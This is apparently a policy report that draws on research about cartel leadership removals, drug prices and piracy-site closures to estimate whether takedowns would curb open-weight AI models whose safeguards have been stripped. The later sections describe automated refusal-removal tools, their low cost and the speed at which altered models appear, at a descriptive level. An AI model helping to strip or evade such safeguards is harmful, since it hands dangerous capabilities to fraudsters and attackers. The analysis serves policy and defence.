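Colombia offers a contrast to Mexico. Police killed Pablo Escobar, the leader of the Medellín cartel, in 1993 and arrested most of the heads of the rival Cali cartel in 1995. Both organizations collapsed, many smaller ones took over the cocaine trade, and the national homicide rate fell for several years. Fragmentation therefore does not always bring more killing, though the fall may have had little to do with the removals. Homicides in Medellín had peaked in 1991, two years before Escobar's death, and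 guerrillas and paramilitaries were fighting a civil war at the same time.

Lessing (2012) compared Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and concluded that crackdowns work better when the state makes them conditional on violence, as police did in some of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, because groups then gain something by avoiding violence. Mexico's government attacked traffickers without making this distinction. Research that García-Ponce reviews suggests this can backfire, because bosses who expect to be removed soon have less reason to keep their peace agreements.

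The evidence on removing leaders is more favourable for rebel and terrorist groups. Johnston (2012) compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, a good design because the government had chosen to strike in both cases. Insurgencies were more likely to end after the successful attempts, and attacks decreased. Calderón and colleagues wanted to make the same comparison for Mexico but had no data on failed raids. Other studies of political groups have findings that conflict with Johnston's. Jordan (2009) found that some groups lasted longer after losing their leader than they otherwise would have. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain research, reports from her work that more bureaucratic groups are harder to damage.

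Price (2012) offers a reason why removing leaders affects terrorist groups and drug organizations differently. Removing a leader should work if the group depends on that person and a replacement is hard to find. Price argues that terrorist groups meet both conditions, and found that they were more likely to die out after losing a leader. Drug organizations usually fail the second condition because the profits attract plenty of candidates. Anyone planning to remove a major distributor of AI models could ask whether the supply depends on that distributor and whether a replacement would be hard to find.

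### Sinaloa after Zambada

The Sinaloa cartel has fragmented about as badly as the Mexican research gave reason to fear. In late July 2024, Guzmán's sons kidnapped Ismael Zambada, a co-founder of the cartel, and flew him to the United States, where the authorities arrested him. The cartel split into Zambada's followers and a faction led by Guzmán's sons, and the two sides are still at war (Verza 2026, *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt*). By July 2026 there were four factions and more than 20 cells, according to *Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa* (Tapia Sandoval 2026).

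The case is imperfect evidence against kingpin arrests because one faction delivered the other's leader to the Americans, which was itself a reason for war. If Zambada had died of natural causes, his followers might have had less to avenge. The kidnapping also suggests that relations within the cartel were already bad, and Poiré and Martínez thought researchers were overlooking this kind of earlier conflict.

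Enforcement has not stopped the fighting. Mexico has deployed about 23% of its troops in Sinaloa and arrested hundreds of people from both factions. A local citizens' group told Verza that the factions have made up for the losses by recruiting ever younger people.

In the latest major arrest, on 20 November 2026, the armed forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores and 15 members of his organization, as Dittmar (2026) reports in *Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*. Meza Flores ran his own group in northern Sinaloa and had sided first with Guzmán's sons and later with Zambada's faction. In October, *Two Years On, the Sinaloa Cartel War Changes Shape* (Dudley, Dittmar and Bonello, 2026) described him as gaining ground. Eleven people died in the violence around his capture (Global News, *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11*, 2026).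 Zambada's faction could lose its advantage because of his arrest, but Dittmar sees no sign that the war is ending.

Vanda Felbab-Brown, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Verza that the capture fits a newer policy of targeting the middle operational ranks, which she considers far more effective than pursuing only the bosses. But Meza Flores led his own organization and was on the FBI's list of its ten most wanted fugitives, so whatever follows his arrest will be weak evidence about targeting middle managers.

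### Jalisco after Oseguera

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has so far held together since Mexican special forces fatally wounded its leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as "El Mencho", on 22 February 2026. García-Ponce describes how the cartel retaliated by blocking highways, burning vehicles and attacking security forces across 20 states. More than 70 people died, but the violence lasted only a few days. Calderón and colleagues had been unable to measure this kind of retaliation.

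García-Ponce wrote in early March that a split with escalating succession fights was the outcome most consistent with past research, but it has not happened. Reports on the succession differed for months. In July the US government said that Oseguera's stepson had taken over, but *US Names El Mencho's Successor* (Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann, 2026) suggested that the cartel might have other plans. In August *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"* (Sanchez, 2026) described the stepson as holding absolute power. By late November, Verza was reporting a change of leadership without the infighting seen in Sinaloa.

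The cartel was also still operating in the southern state of Guerrero in November and seeking alliances with local groups, according to *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026). *Descartan en EU fractura de CJNG, tras muerte de 'El Mencho'* (Vanguardia, 2026) summarizes an analysis published in the United States, which concluded that government pressure had weakened the cartel somewhat but had not fractured it.

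Observers give incompatible explanations for this cohesion. García-Ponce, following the security analyst Eduardo Guerrero, describes the cartel as a network of semi-independent regional franchises whose managers could carry on without a national boss. Verza describes a pyramid with a clear chain of command. If Verza is right, the cartel's cohesion is surprising, because Calderón and colleagues expected hierarchical organizations to be more vulnerable.

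The government may have helped to settle the succession. Two months after Oseguera's death, it arrested Audias Flores Silva, one of two likely successors whom observers had expected to clash. This left the other, Oseguera's stepson, without his main competitor. The security analyst David Saucedo told Verza that later arrests of regional leaders had also indirectly strengthened the stepson. The arrests may have prevented a war within the cartel and preserved it.

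Jalisco did not repeat Sinaloa's immediate collapse into civil war, but nine months is too short to rule out the slower fragmentation that Phillips found. National figures are also inconclusive. Homicides in Mexico have declined under the current government, but disappearances and extortion have not, and some of the disappeared were presumably murdered but never counted as homicides.

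## What enforcement did to the amount and price of drugs

Capturing a drug lord could make drugs scarcer even if it also led to more killing, so the effect on supply has to be assessed separately. The available evidence suggests that removing leaders made little lasting difference. The political scientist Charles Brockett looked at Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, where large organizations broke up after losing their leaders. Good Authority reports that trafficking there either stayed stable or dipped and then rebounded. *The Kingpin Fallacy* (Wrate and Saul, 2026) reports that a project run by the security think tank RUSI Europe with the European Union also found, in 2025, that removing senior criminals moved trafficking routes but had limited effect on supply.

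Wrate and Saul also point to cocaine production, which by UN estimates grew from 92 tonnes in 1990 to 2,664 tonnes in 2023. The 1990 figure presumably covers only Colombia, since Americans alone were consuming about 450 tonnes a year by 1992, according to estimates in *Gangs and Crime Deterrence* (Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain, 2006). The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against enforcement than it looks. Colombian production doubled in the 1990s, the decade in which police broke the Medellín and Cali cartels, but much of the increase was production that had moved from Peru and Bolivia. Some US estimates put growth for the whole Andean region at no more than 20% between 1991 and 2001. Supply survived the loss of both cartels but did not grow sharply straight afterwards.

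Wrate and Saul write that the US street price and purity of cocaine and methamphetamine have stayed fairly stable or fallen since Mexico began capturing leaders in 2006. Their summary groups price and purity together, but a fall in purity, unlike a fall in price, would suggest that a drug had become scarcer. It also omits a rise in the price of cocaine between 2006 and 2009, which researchers have traced mainly to Colombia.

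### Why the figures are poor

Seizures are a poor measure of the cocaine supply, because they may rise when police work harder or when more cocaine is passing through. Surveys of drug use are not much better, because heavy users account for an estimated 84% of spending on cocaine and the homeless among them rarely answer surveys. Official figures can also be absurd. Aziani (2026) recalls in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* that US agencies in the early 1970s counted 200,000 heroin addicts in New York City, each needing $30 a day. To pay for that, the addicts would have had to steal about ten times the value of all the property that New Yorkers reported stolen.

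Prices are more trustworthy because undercover agents record what they pay. But *Purity Price and Production* points out that street sales are usually for round sums such as $10 or $20. A dealer who runs short can dilute the drug and charge the same. Researchers therefore adjust for purity. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, for example, the price is $200 per pure gram.

### Enforcement as a tax on sellers

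*Risks and Prices*, a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, gives the standard account of how enforcement affects drug prices. Dealers want to make a profit, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to buyers, much as a shop passes on a tax. If police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers must send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and users pay for the half kilogram that was seized.

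Dealers also want payment for risk. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) gives the example of a dealer who would serve a particular prison sentence for $500,000 and has a 50% chance of receiving it. That dealer needs to earn about $250,000 more than in a safe job. The paper's breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 suggests that payment for risk made up more than half the price.

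| What the buyer's money paid for | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Cocaine at the wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Smuggling into the United States | 12% |
| Retail dealers' labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Risk of prison | 24% |
| Risk of injury or death | 33% |

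The last figure is probably too high for other times and places, because it comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine trade there was unusually violent. Still, prohibition clearly makes cocaine expensive. A courier company would fly a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 over the same route.

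The tax account also explains why arresting an easily replaced trafficker has little lasting effect on the price. In the long run the price depends on how much the replacement wants to be paid, and an arrest raises that only if it makes the job look more dangerous. Replacements are plentiful in an old market, partly because dealers coming out of prison struggle to find legal work.

Enforcement against leaders accounts for an especially small share of the cost that enforcement adds to drugs. Most people in American prisons for drug offences are retail dealers and low-level employees, and a retail dealer has to recover the cost of the risk from far fewer grams than an importer does. Reuter and Kleiman concluded that raising the risks for importers and high-level distributors would probably have only modest effects on retail prices.

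How much enforcement raises street prices depends on how dealers pass on increases in the border price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500 a gram on the street, and better enforcement raises the border price to $75,000. If dealers pass on only the extra cost, the street price rises by $25 a gram, or 5%. But some of their costs, such as losses to employee theft, grow with the value of the drug. If all their costs grew in proportion to its value, the street price would rise by 50% too. Caulkins and Reuter consider the question open but suspect the answer lies between the two.

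The long-term trend is the biggest difficulty for the theory. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost a quarter as much. Weak demand can't be the main reason for the drop, because the price fell fastest in the 1980s, while the market was expanding. Dealers may have wanted less compensation for physical danger as the trade became less violent. Kuziemko and Levitt, whose work Mansour and colleagues discuss, argue that producing and distributing cocaine became more efficient and that the price would have fallen further without the extra imprisonment.

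Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure increases prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. The few studies they found all had substantial problems, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a modest amount of enforcement achieves most of what prohibition can achieve, and that adding more enforcement in an established market does little.

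Enforcement may work better against new markets. While buyers and sellers are few, they have trouble finding each other, and police can make selling risky. If sales then grow faster than enforcement, the risk per kilogram falls. For example, it halves when sales increase tenfold and enforcement only fivefold. In most models of drug epidemics, a market that reaches a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size will keep growing by itself. The idea is sensible but hard to test, because researchers can't measure markets that enforcement prevented from forming.

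### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

A scarce ingredient may be harder to replace than a trafficker, because many people can take over a trafficker's role. Methamphetamine producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold remedies. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

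In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used Californian data to track the aftermath. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%.

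Arrests for methamphetamine offences also halved, and data from hospitals, treatment centres and drug tests showed declines too. The fall in arrests alone might only mean that police were looking elsewhere, but together these measures are strong evidence that enforcement can reduce drug use. There was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The loss of more than half the known supply of an essential ingredient reduced availability only temporarily. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but they were approaching their earlier levels within eighteen months.

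Later controls had less effect on the methamphetamine market. Many US states restricted sales of cold medicines that people could turn into the drug at home. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but finds no matching change in the wider market. The most likely reason is that home laboratories were numerous but made little of the drug. Correctional News attributes most of the supply to industrial operations, which did not buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

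A more recent, and possibly more encouraging, example is the 2024 fall in US overdose deaths, which had exceeded 100,000 a year in the early 2020s. Wrate and Saul partly attribute the fall to disrupted supplies of precursor chemicals, but several other policies changed at the time, so it is hard to say how much the disruption mattered.

### Seizures in Colombia

In 2006 the Colombian government put less effort into destroying coca crops and more into intercepting shipments and finding processing laboratories. According to Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo's *Scarcity without Leviathan*, published by the Cato Institute, annual cocaine seizures rose from 127 to 203 tonnes between 2006 and 2009, and the amount of Colombian cocaine left for the market fell from 522 to 200 tonnes.

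The extra seizures directly account for 76 of the missing 322 tonnes, less than a quarter. The rest implies that production fell too, perhaps because the government was destroying laboratories, although estimates of production are uncertain.

American prices rose during the shortage. The price of a pure gram went from about $135 to $185 for retail purchases of up to two grams, and from $40 to $68 for wholesale purchases of 10 to 50 grams. These figures give a rough test of how wholesale price increases affect retail prices. If retail dealers had passed on only the extra wholesale cost, their price would have risen by about $28 a gram, and if it had risen by the same percentage as the wholesale price, by about $95. It rose by $50, which fits Caulkins and Reuter's guess that the true effect lies between the two.

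A shortage can increase violence when users don't cut back much, because traffickers have more revenue to fight over. With the retail price up by 37%, total spending on cocaine rises unless people buy at least 27% less. By comparing months with more and fewer Colombian seizures, Castillo and colleagues estimated that the shortage accounted for 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009. In the model of trafficking in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020), the state can reduce violence without increasing supply only if it targets the most violent traffickers.

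Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) conclude in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that each further cut in production costs society more when buyers or sellers respond less to price. The Colombian cut was also temporary. The country produced an estimated 2,664 tonnes in 2023, about four times its 2006 production, calculated as seizures plus net supply.

### Would a monopolist sell less?

Breaking up a cartel might even increase supply. The economist James Buchanan made this argument in *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972, published 1973). The usual objection to monopolies is that they sell too little at too high a price, but selling less is an advantage if the product is harmful.

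Suppose buyers will take Q units of a drug when the price is P = 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. A single seller makes a profit of (100 − Q − 20) × Q, which is highest at 40 units and a price of $60. Selling a 41st unit would bring in $59, but the seller would have to cut the price of the other 40 by a dollar each. The extra $19 in revenue would not cover the $20 cost of supplying the unit.

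Now suppose four sellers share the market and each decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. If each started with ten units, the total would still be 40 and the price $60. But a seller who added a unit would get $59 for it and lose only $10 on its other units, because its three competitors would bear the rest of the loss. Its revenue would rise by $49, and the extra unit would cost it $20. All four sellers have the same reason to expand, and they stop at 16 units each, which brings the total to 64 and the price down to $36.

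If n sellers each have costs of c dollars a unit, they produce n/(n + 1) × (100 − c) units in total. Enforcement must therefore raise each seller's cost to $50 a unit, two and a half times the original, to bring the total output of four sellers back down to 40 units.

| Sellers | Output at a cost of $20 | Price | Cost at which output returns to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60 | $20 |
| 2 | 53 | $47 | $40 |
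| 4 | 64 | $36 | $50 |
| 10 | 73 | $27 | $56 |
| Very many | 80 | $20 | $60 |

Most of the increase comes from the first few splits. Going from one seller to two adds 13 units, while going from ten to twenty adds fewer than four. Buchanan's argument therefore matters when one organization really controls the market, but hardly at all when the market already has many sellers.

The example also assumes that small sellers are as efficient as the monopolist. If the breakup destroys smuggling routes and contacts and pushes the small sellers' costs above $50, output is lower than before. Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, considers the same argument for legal products such as beer and raises another problem. A monopolist who can charge each customer a different price has no reason to hold back sales. In the example, such a seller would supply 80 units,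 as many as a fully competitive market.

### How enforcement could break up a cartel

Buchanan took the number of sellers as given, but Mansour and colleagues built a model in which enforcement changes it. In their model, three criminals choose whether to work as one gang, as a pair and a loner, or separately. Each gang pays a fixed cost, which is a reason to stay together. But when police detect one member, they catch the whole gang, and the punishment grows with the amount the gang sells. A member who leaves no longer shares profits with the others or risks being caught because of them.

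As long as the gangs stay the same, tougher enforcement reduces output, just as in the tax account. But past a certain point, a member leaves to form a rival gang, and output jumps. Suppose demand is the same as before, the only production cost is a fixed $600 per gang, and the expected punishment is $2 per unit sold for each member of the gang. Three members then stay together in one gang and sell 47 units at $53 each. If the punishment rises to $3, one member leaves, and the two rival gangs together sell about 64 units at $36 each, which is over a third more units than before.

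In the model, the gang splits because its members calculate that they would do better apart, not because it loses its leader. It would also split if demand grew enough, even with no change in enforcement. The result depends heavily on the assumption that police punish large gangs more severely, which Mansour and colleagues based partly on the US Kingpin Act of 1999.

### Whether cartels behaved like monopolists

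Mansour and colleagues saw a resemblance to Colombia, where 80 to 250 organizations took over the cocaine trade after the Medellín and Cali cartels collapsed. They acknowledged that no evidence confirms how far the cartels had controlled prices. Caulkins and Reuter wrote that experts had come to accept that drug markets are generally competitive, and attributed the high price of smuggling to risk rather than monopoly.

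The timing of price changes suggests that the cartels had not been keeping prices high. American cocaine prices fell steeply in the 1980s, when the Medellín cartel was at its most powerful, and changed little in the 1990s, when the Medellín and Cali cartels both collapsed. If the cartels had been restricting supply, the steep fall should have come after they collapsed.

Some sellers did have local power over prices. Levitt and Venkatesh used a Chicago street gang's accounts and found signs of this power on the gang's own turf. Bruhn (2021) found that gangs facing more competition tend to generate more crime, but not in the way simple market models predict. Still, a monopoly on a few street corners gives a seller far less power than control of a country's cocaine supply would.

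A Colombian cartel also had little influence over what Americans paid. A gram that sold for over $100 in Chicago cost barely $1 when it left Colombia. If competition had halved the export price and dealers had passed on exactly what they saved, the buyer in Chicago would have paid about 50 cents less.

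## Why copied files are replaced differently from drugs

Many findings about drug enforcement depend on users consuming what they buy, sellers competing for money and territory, or smuggling being expensive. AI models differ in each respect. People can run a model as often as they like, most distributors give their files away, and a copy costs almost nothing. The drug research is therefore a guide only where the causes of its findings also exist in file sharing.

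### Which drug findings carry over

A drug shortage, such as the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, soon affects long-time users because they have to keep buying. A model doesn't run out, so someone who downloaded one last year can keep using it. Even a complete halt to downloads would affect only newcomers and people who want a newer model.

Drug dealers charge more when they face more risk, and a shortage makes dealing more lucrative for whoever steps in. Free downloads have no price that could rise, so a shortage doesn't create the same financial incentive to replace a distributor. Hobbyists who share models might also give up sooner than dealers, since nobody pays them for risking a lawsuit or a lost account.

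Sharing a model takes so little effort that hobbyists don't need much of a reason to do it, and some have political reasons. The developer of a tool that automates the removal of refusals told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The developer is preparing to keep the tool available if hosts delete altered models. Takedowns could make people with such views more determined, but there is too little evidence about distributors' motives to say how many hold them.

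Money matters more to services that run models for their customers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that the company that commissioned the Mistral-based model charges $0.20 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that customers send to its main uncensored model, and $0.50 for a role-play version. Because the company has revenue to lose, the economics of risk and price fits it better than a hobbyist. Such services were still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one safety-removed model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for paid access to models (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*).

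One cause of the killing in Mexico was that only one group can control a border crossing. This doesn't apply to file sharing, because any number of accounts can offer the same model. 10a Labs found that repackagers take files from producers' public pages without visible coordination, and this brings the producers' models more users.

| Finding about drugs | Cause | Does it apply to unsafe models? |
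|---|---|---|
| Lieutenants fight to succeed a captured leader | The leader's income and territory | Hardly. Most accounts have followers but little income to inherit |
| Rivals attack a weakened group | Only one group can hold a smuggling route | No |
| Newcomers replace those whom police remove | The customers are still there | Yes, and starting up is cheaper |
| Enforcement raises prices | Dealers charge for risk | Only to paid services |
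| Breaking up a monopoly increases supply | A monopolist sells less to keep the price up | No. Someone who charges nothing has no reason to hold back |
| Harsher punishment of large gangs makes them split | Members share each other's risk | Possibly. A team can easily open several accounts, though each has to find followers |
| Losing a scarce ingredient cuts drug use for months | Producers can't work without it | Only to new models |

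### Existing models and new ones

The last row of the table depends on a distinction between stock and flow. The stock is every copy of an unsafe model that already exists, including those on private computers. The flow is the new unsafe models that appear each month.

Takedowns barely touch the stock because, as AISI points out, people can keep copies on private systems and pass them on.

Old models do fall behind, however. According to CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released on 16 June 2026. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on tests of writing exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the trade publication TechInformed reports. Z.ai's own tests, which also gave GLM-5.2 about 24%, put GLM-5.3 at 54% in August, according to the German technology site KIberblick. Someone who lost access to new models on 1 July would have had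 one of the best open models at the time, but by September its score would have been less than half that of the newest one.

How quickly an old model loses its value depends on the use. A fraudster who wants fluent phishing emails may be satisfied with a model from 2024. 10a Labs describes one developer whose hacking assistant and malware generator both run on a version of Dolphin based on Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023. Deepfake models lose value even more slowly, because an old one still produces recognizable pictures of the same person. Most of the harm to people already depicted comes from models already in circulation, so controlling the supply of new models mainly protects people whom nobody has made a model of yet.

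Hosts would have to act quickly to control the flow of language models with their safeguards removed. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found altered versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 on Hugging Face. One producer in 10a Labs' data altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, and Sokhansanj cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

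Even if a host deleted every altered copy within hours, people could still download the laboratory's original and alter it themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could do this, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. Slowing the spread of altered copies therefore mostly hinders people who rely on others to make them. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a lag that gives defenders time to prepare. If hosts could delay altered versions by a month, defenders would have 14% to 25% longer to prepare for these less skilled attackers, but no extra time against those who can alter models themselves.

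The number of new safety-removed models also depends on what laboratories publish. Sokhansanj saw uploads of these models jump after major releases, such as Llama 2 in July 2023, and growth slow in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. This is only a correlation, but other data also suggest that producers work with whatever models are available. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6% of safety-removed repositories before March 2025 and 32.1% after. If one laboratory stopped publishing weights, producers would probably switch to another's.

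### The chance that a model survives

Suppose that k copies of a model are online, and that a takedown removes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are removed is p^k, so the chance that at least one remains is 1 − p^k. If each model had three copies and each copy had a 90% chance of being removed, about 27% of models (1 − 0.9³) would still be available after the takedown.

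Three is close to the average, since 10a Labs found 2.4 repackaged copies for every original, or 3.4 files including the original. But the number varies widely between producers. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. That leaves about 6,360 copies for the other 3,279 originals, or 1.9 per model. Even that average includes the Mistral-based model with its 73 copies, so many models may have none.

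10a Labs concludes that removing producers does not meaningfully reduce availability. That is convincing for models with many copies, but if the producer's page has the only copy, deleting it leaves no copy online.

The formula also treats the copies as independent, but copies on one host are not. Hugging Face could remove them all or leave them all up with a single policy decision. The last column of the table shows the result if there is a 90% chance that one decision removes every copy.

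| Files online, including the original | Chance of survival if each has a 90% chance of removal | If each has a 99% chance | If one decision removes all of them, with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 (about average outside the most-copied producer's work) | 27% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 (about average for the most-copied producer) | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 74 (the Mistral-based model) | over 99.9% | 52% | 10% |

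If removals are independent, at least one of the Mistral-based model's 74 files is almost certain to survive, even if each has a 90% chance of being removed. If all 74 are on one host, which can remove them together, the model is no more likely to survive than one with a single copy. The number of hosts that decide separately is therefore a better value for k than the number of files. With two such hosts and a 90% chance of removal at each, a model has a 19% chance of surviving, however many copies each host has.

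Lin and colleagues found no copies on other platforms for two thirds of the models that Hugging Face removed for safety reasons, so those models may have no public copy anywhere else. Large repackagers create a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since closing one of their accounts would delete copies of many models at once.

Private copies can undo a takedown, because anyone who has the file can upload it again. If 1,000 people have a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of uploading it again, the chance that at least one will is 63%. If ten people have it, the chance is 1%. A takedown could therefore permanently remove many obscure models from public sites while the popular ones come back.

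A surviving copy may also be worse than the original, because compression discards information that nobody can recover. If only compressed copies survived, people could still use the model, but not the full-size version that most seem to prefer.

### What automation did to the cost of entry

Removing a model's refusals took specialist knowledge until late 2025, when a free tool automated the process. The head of an AI security company told NPR that the work used to require a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

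Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, so new producers were arriving at about 92 a month, up from 29.

The tool probably caused much of this increase, but not all of it. Production had already been growing, so the rate just before the release was probably higher than the 22-month average. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the 338 originals a month in early 2026 to the tool, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of the tool's users would also have altered models even without it. However, the 54% may be too low, because about a fifth of all originals carried no information about how they were made.

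The tool's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them had published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who removed refusals by further training, even though the tool's users had had less time to publish a second. However, some of them were presumably experienced producers who had switched tools.

The most-copied producer has made 192 originals in total. At the new rate, producers as a group publish that many in about 17 days. If a host closed the most-copied producer's account, others could soon match the number of models. Matching the reach of those models would be harder, because other producers' models each attract only about a fifth as many copies.

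### What is still scarce

Newcomers also have to earn users' trust. A model's name is a poor guide to how well it works. Among the safety-removed models that Sokhansanj tested, compliance rates had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Most people won't run tests like these, so they have reason to choose an account whose earlier models worked. Downloads can also contain malicious code, although newer file formats have made this less likely. Someone who copied all of the largest repackager's files would not acquire its history, which includes about 3,000 public discussions on its request page.

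Users also have to find the model. A Dolphin model re-uploaded under another name would not inherit Dolphin's default place in Ollama's registry, and on Hugging Face it would start with no downloads or likes. Sokhansanj found that many repositories of compressed models had few downloads, so uploading a file isn't enough to attract users.

Convenient formats may matter more than the number of models. In mid-2024, developers published about 30 applications a month on GitHub that used or recommended models with their safeguards removed. By late 2025, they published 140 to 188 a month. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the automation tool came out, and 10a Labs attributes this to improvements in Ollama. The timing fits that explanation, but AI coding assistants were also making applications easier to write. If 10a Labs is right, removing the one-command installation could reduce use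 even with the files still online.

Storage is a problem only for the largest models. The most common repository size in Sokhansanj's data was 15.8 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and would take about 31 hours to download at the same speed. Far fewer people are likely to keep a spare copy of a file that size. Public hosts currently cover most of distributors' storage and bandwidth costs, so a hobbyist whose account was closed would have to pay those costs or find another host. Producers mostly avoid the problem by altering small models. Of the repositories 10a Labs found, 41% held models with three to eight billion weights.

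The need for computing power is harder to avoid. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Renting is affordable, and AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with the unaltered GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at Z.ai's own prices. But to run an altered version of such a large model, most people would need a company to offer it or rent them the machines, and that company can refuse.

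## What closing online drug markets and piracy sites did

Websites that distribute illegal goods leave records of visits, sales and customer reviews, so researchers could often track what happened week by week after police or courts closed one. Film piracy is the closest of these cases to unsafe models, because both involve files that people can copy for almost nothing. Online drug markets and services that sell cyberattacks are less similar because their customers must keep buying, but they also depend on websites that are cheap to replace.

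### A piracy site with most of the traffic

In early 2011, kino.to received about 79% of visits to German websites that streamed films and television without a licence. The site listed links, on average about ten per film, to copies that people had uploaded to file-storage services called cyberlockers. It stored hardly any of the videos itself. On 8 June 2011 police seized the site and arrested its operators. Six members of its management later received prison sentences of up to four and a half years.

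Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, used browsing records from 5,000 people in Germany and 15,000 in France, Italy and the UK, where almost nobody visited kino.to. Compared with people in the other countries, former kino.to users made about 27% fewer visits to piracy sites after the closure. The fall would have been around 80% if none of them had switched to other piracy sites. The actual fall was steepest in the first five weeks. Total German visits to piracy sites then rose almost to their old level by the end of the year, though former kino.to users still made fewer visits than before.

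The paper also gives a much smaller figure, an overall reduction of 4.5% in Germany. That is the average percentage change across everyone in the German sample, 83% of whom had never used kino.to. It is a poor measure of how far total piracy traffic fell, because a person who never watched pirated films counts as much as one who watched them every night.

Supply became more fragmented. The HHI for the German sites fell from about 6,500 before the closure to 3,000 in the week it happened, then rose to 4,000 as visitors moved to the largest surviving site. Four weeks after the closure, a new site with a name similar to kino.to's opened and immediately took 20% of the visits, and the HHI dropped to about 2,000. By December it was back near 3,000, with traffic split roughly equally between the largest surviving site, the new site and 17 smaller sites combined.

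The drop from 4,000 to 2,000 coincided with the recovery in piracy. The newcomer added visits to the market without reducing visits to the largest surviving site. Aguiar and colleagues argue that the next crackdown would probably cost more and achieve less, because no single site dominated the market any longer. But they had only six months of data after the closure, and one of the sites may have become dominant later.

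Users' reactions depended partly on whether they already knew of other piracy sites. About 43% of kino.to's users had also visited such sites before the closure, and they increased their visits to them more than the users who had relied on kino.to alone. The second group made about 2.6% more visits to cinema websites. Neither group turned to legal streaming services or bought noticeably more DVDs, but Germany had few legal streaming services in 2011.

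Publicity may have brought in new users. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read about its closure then increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35% more than those who did not. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that described streaming as legally safe or named other sites. Only 100 people in the sample fell into this group of readers, and the figure may overstate the articles' influence because someone who clicks on an article about a piracy site may already be looking for one.

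### Removing the files themselves

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, so it stored the kind of files that kino.to only linked to. It reportedly held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) and at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Department of Justice shut it down on 19 January 2012 and seized its servers.

Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied how Megaupload's closure affected legal sales. Three large film studios gave them weekly figures for digital purchases and rentals in 12 countries. Megaupload's popularity varied widely among these countries. In December 2011, fewer than 2% of American internet users visited it or its sister site, compared with nearly 17% in Spain. If the closure turned some pirates into paying customers, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular.

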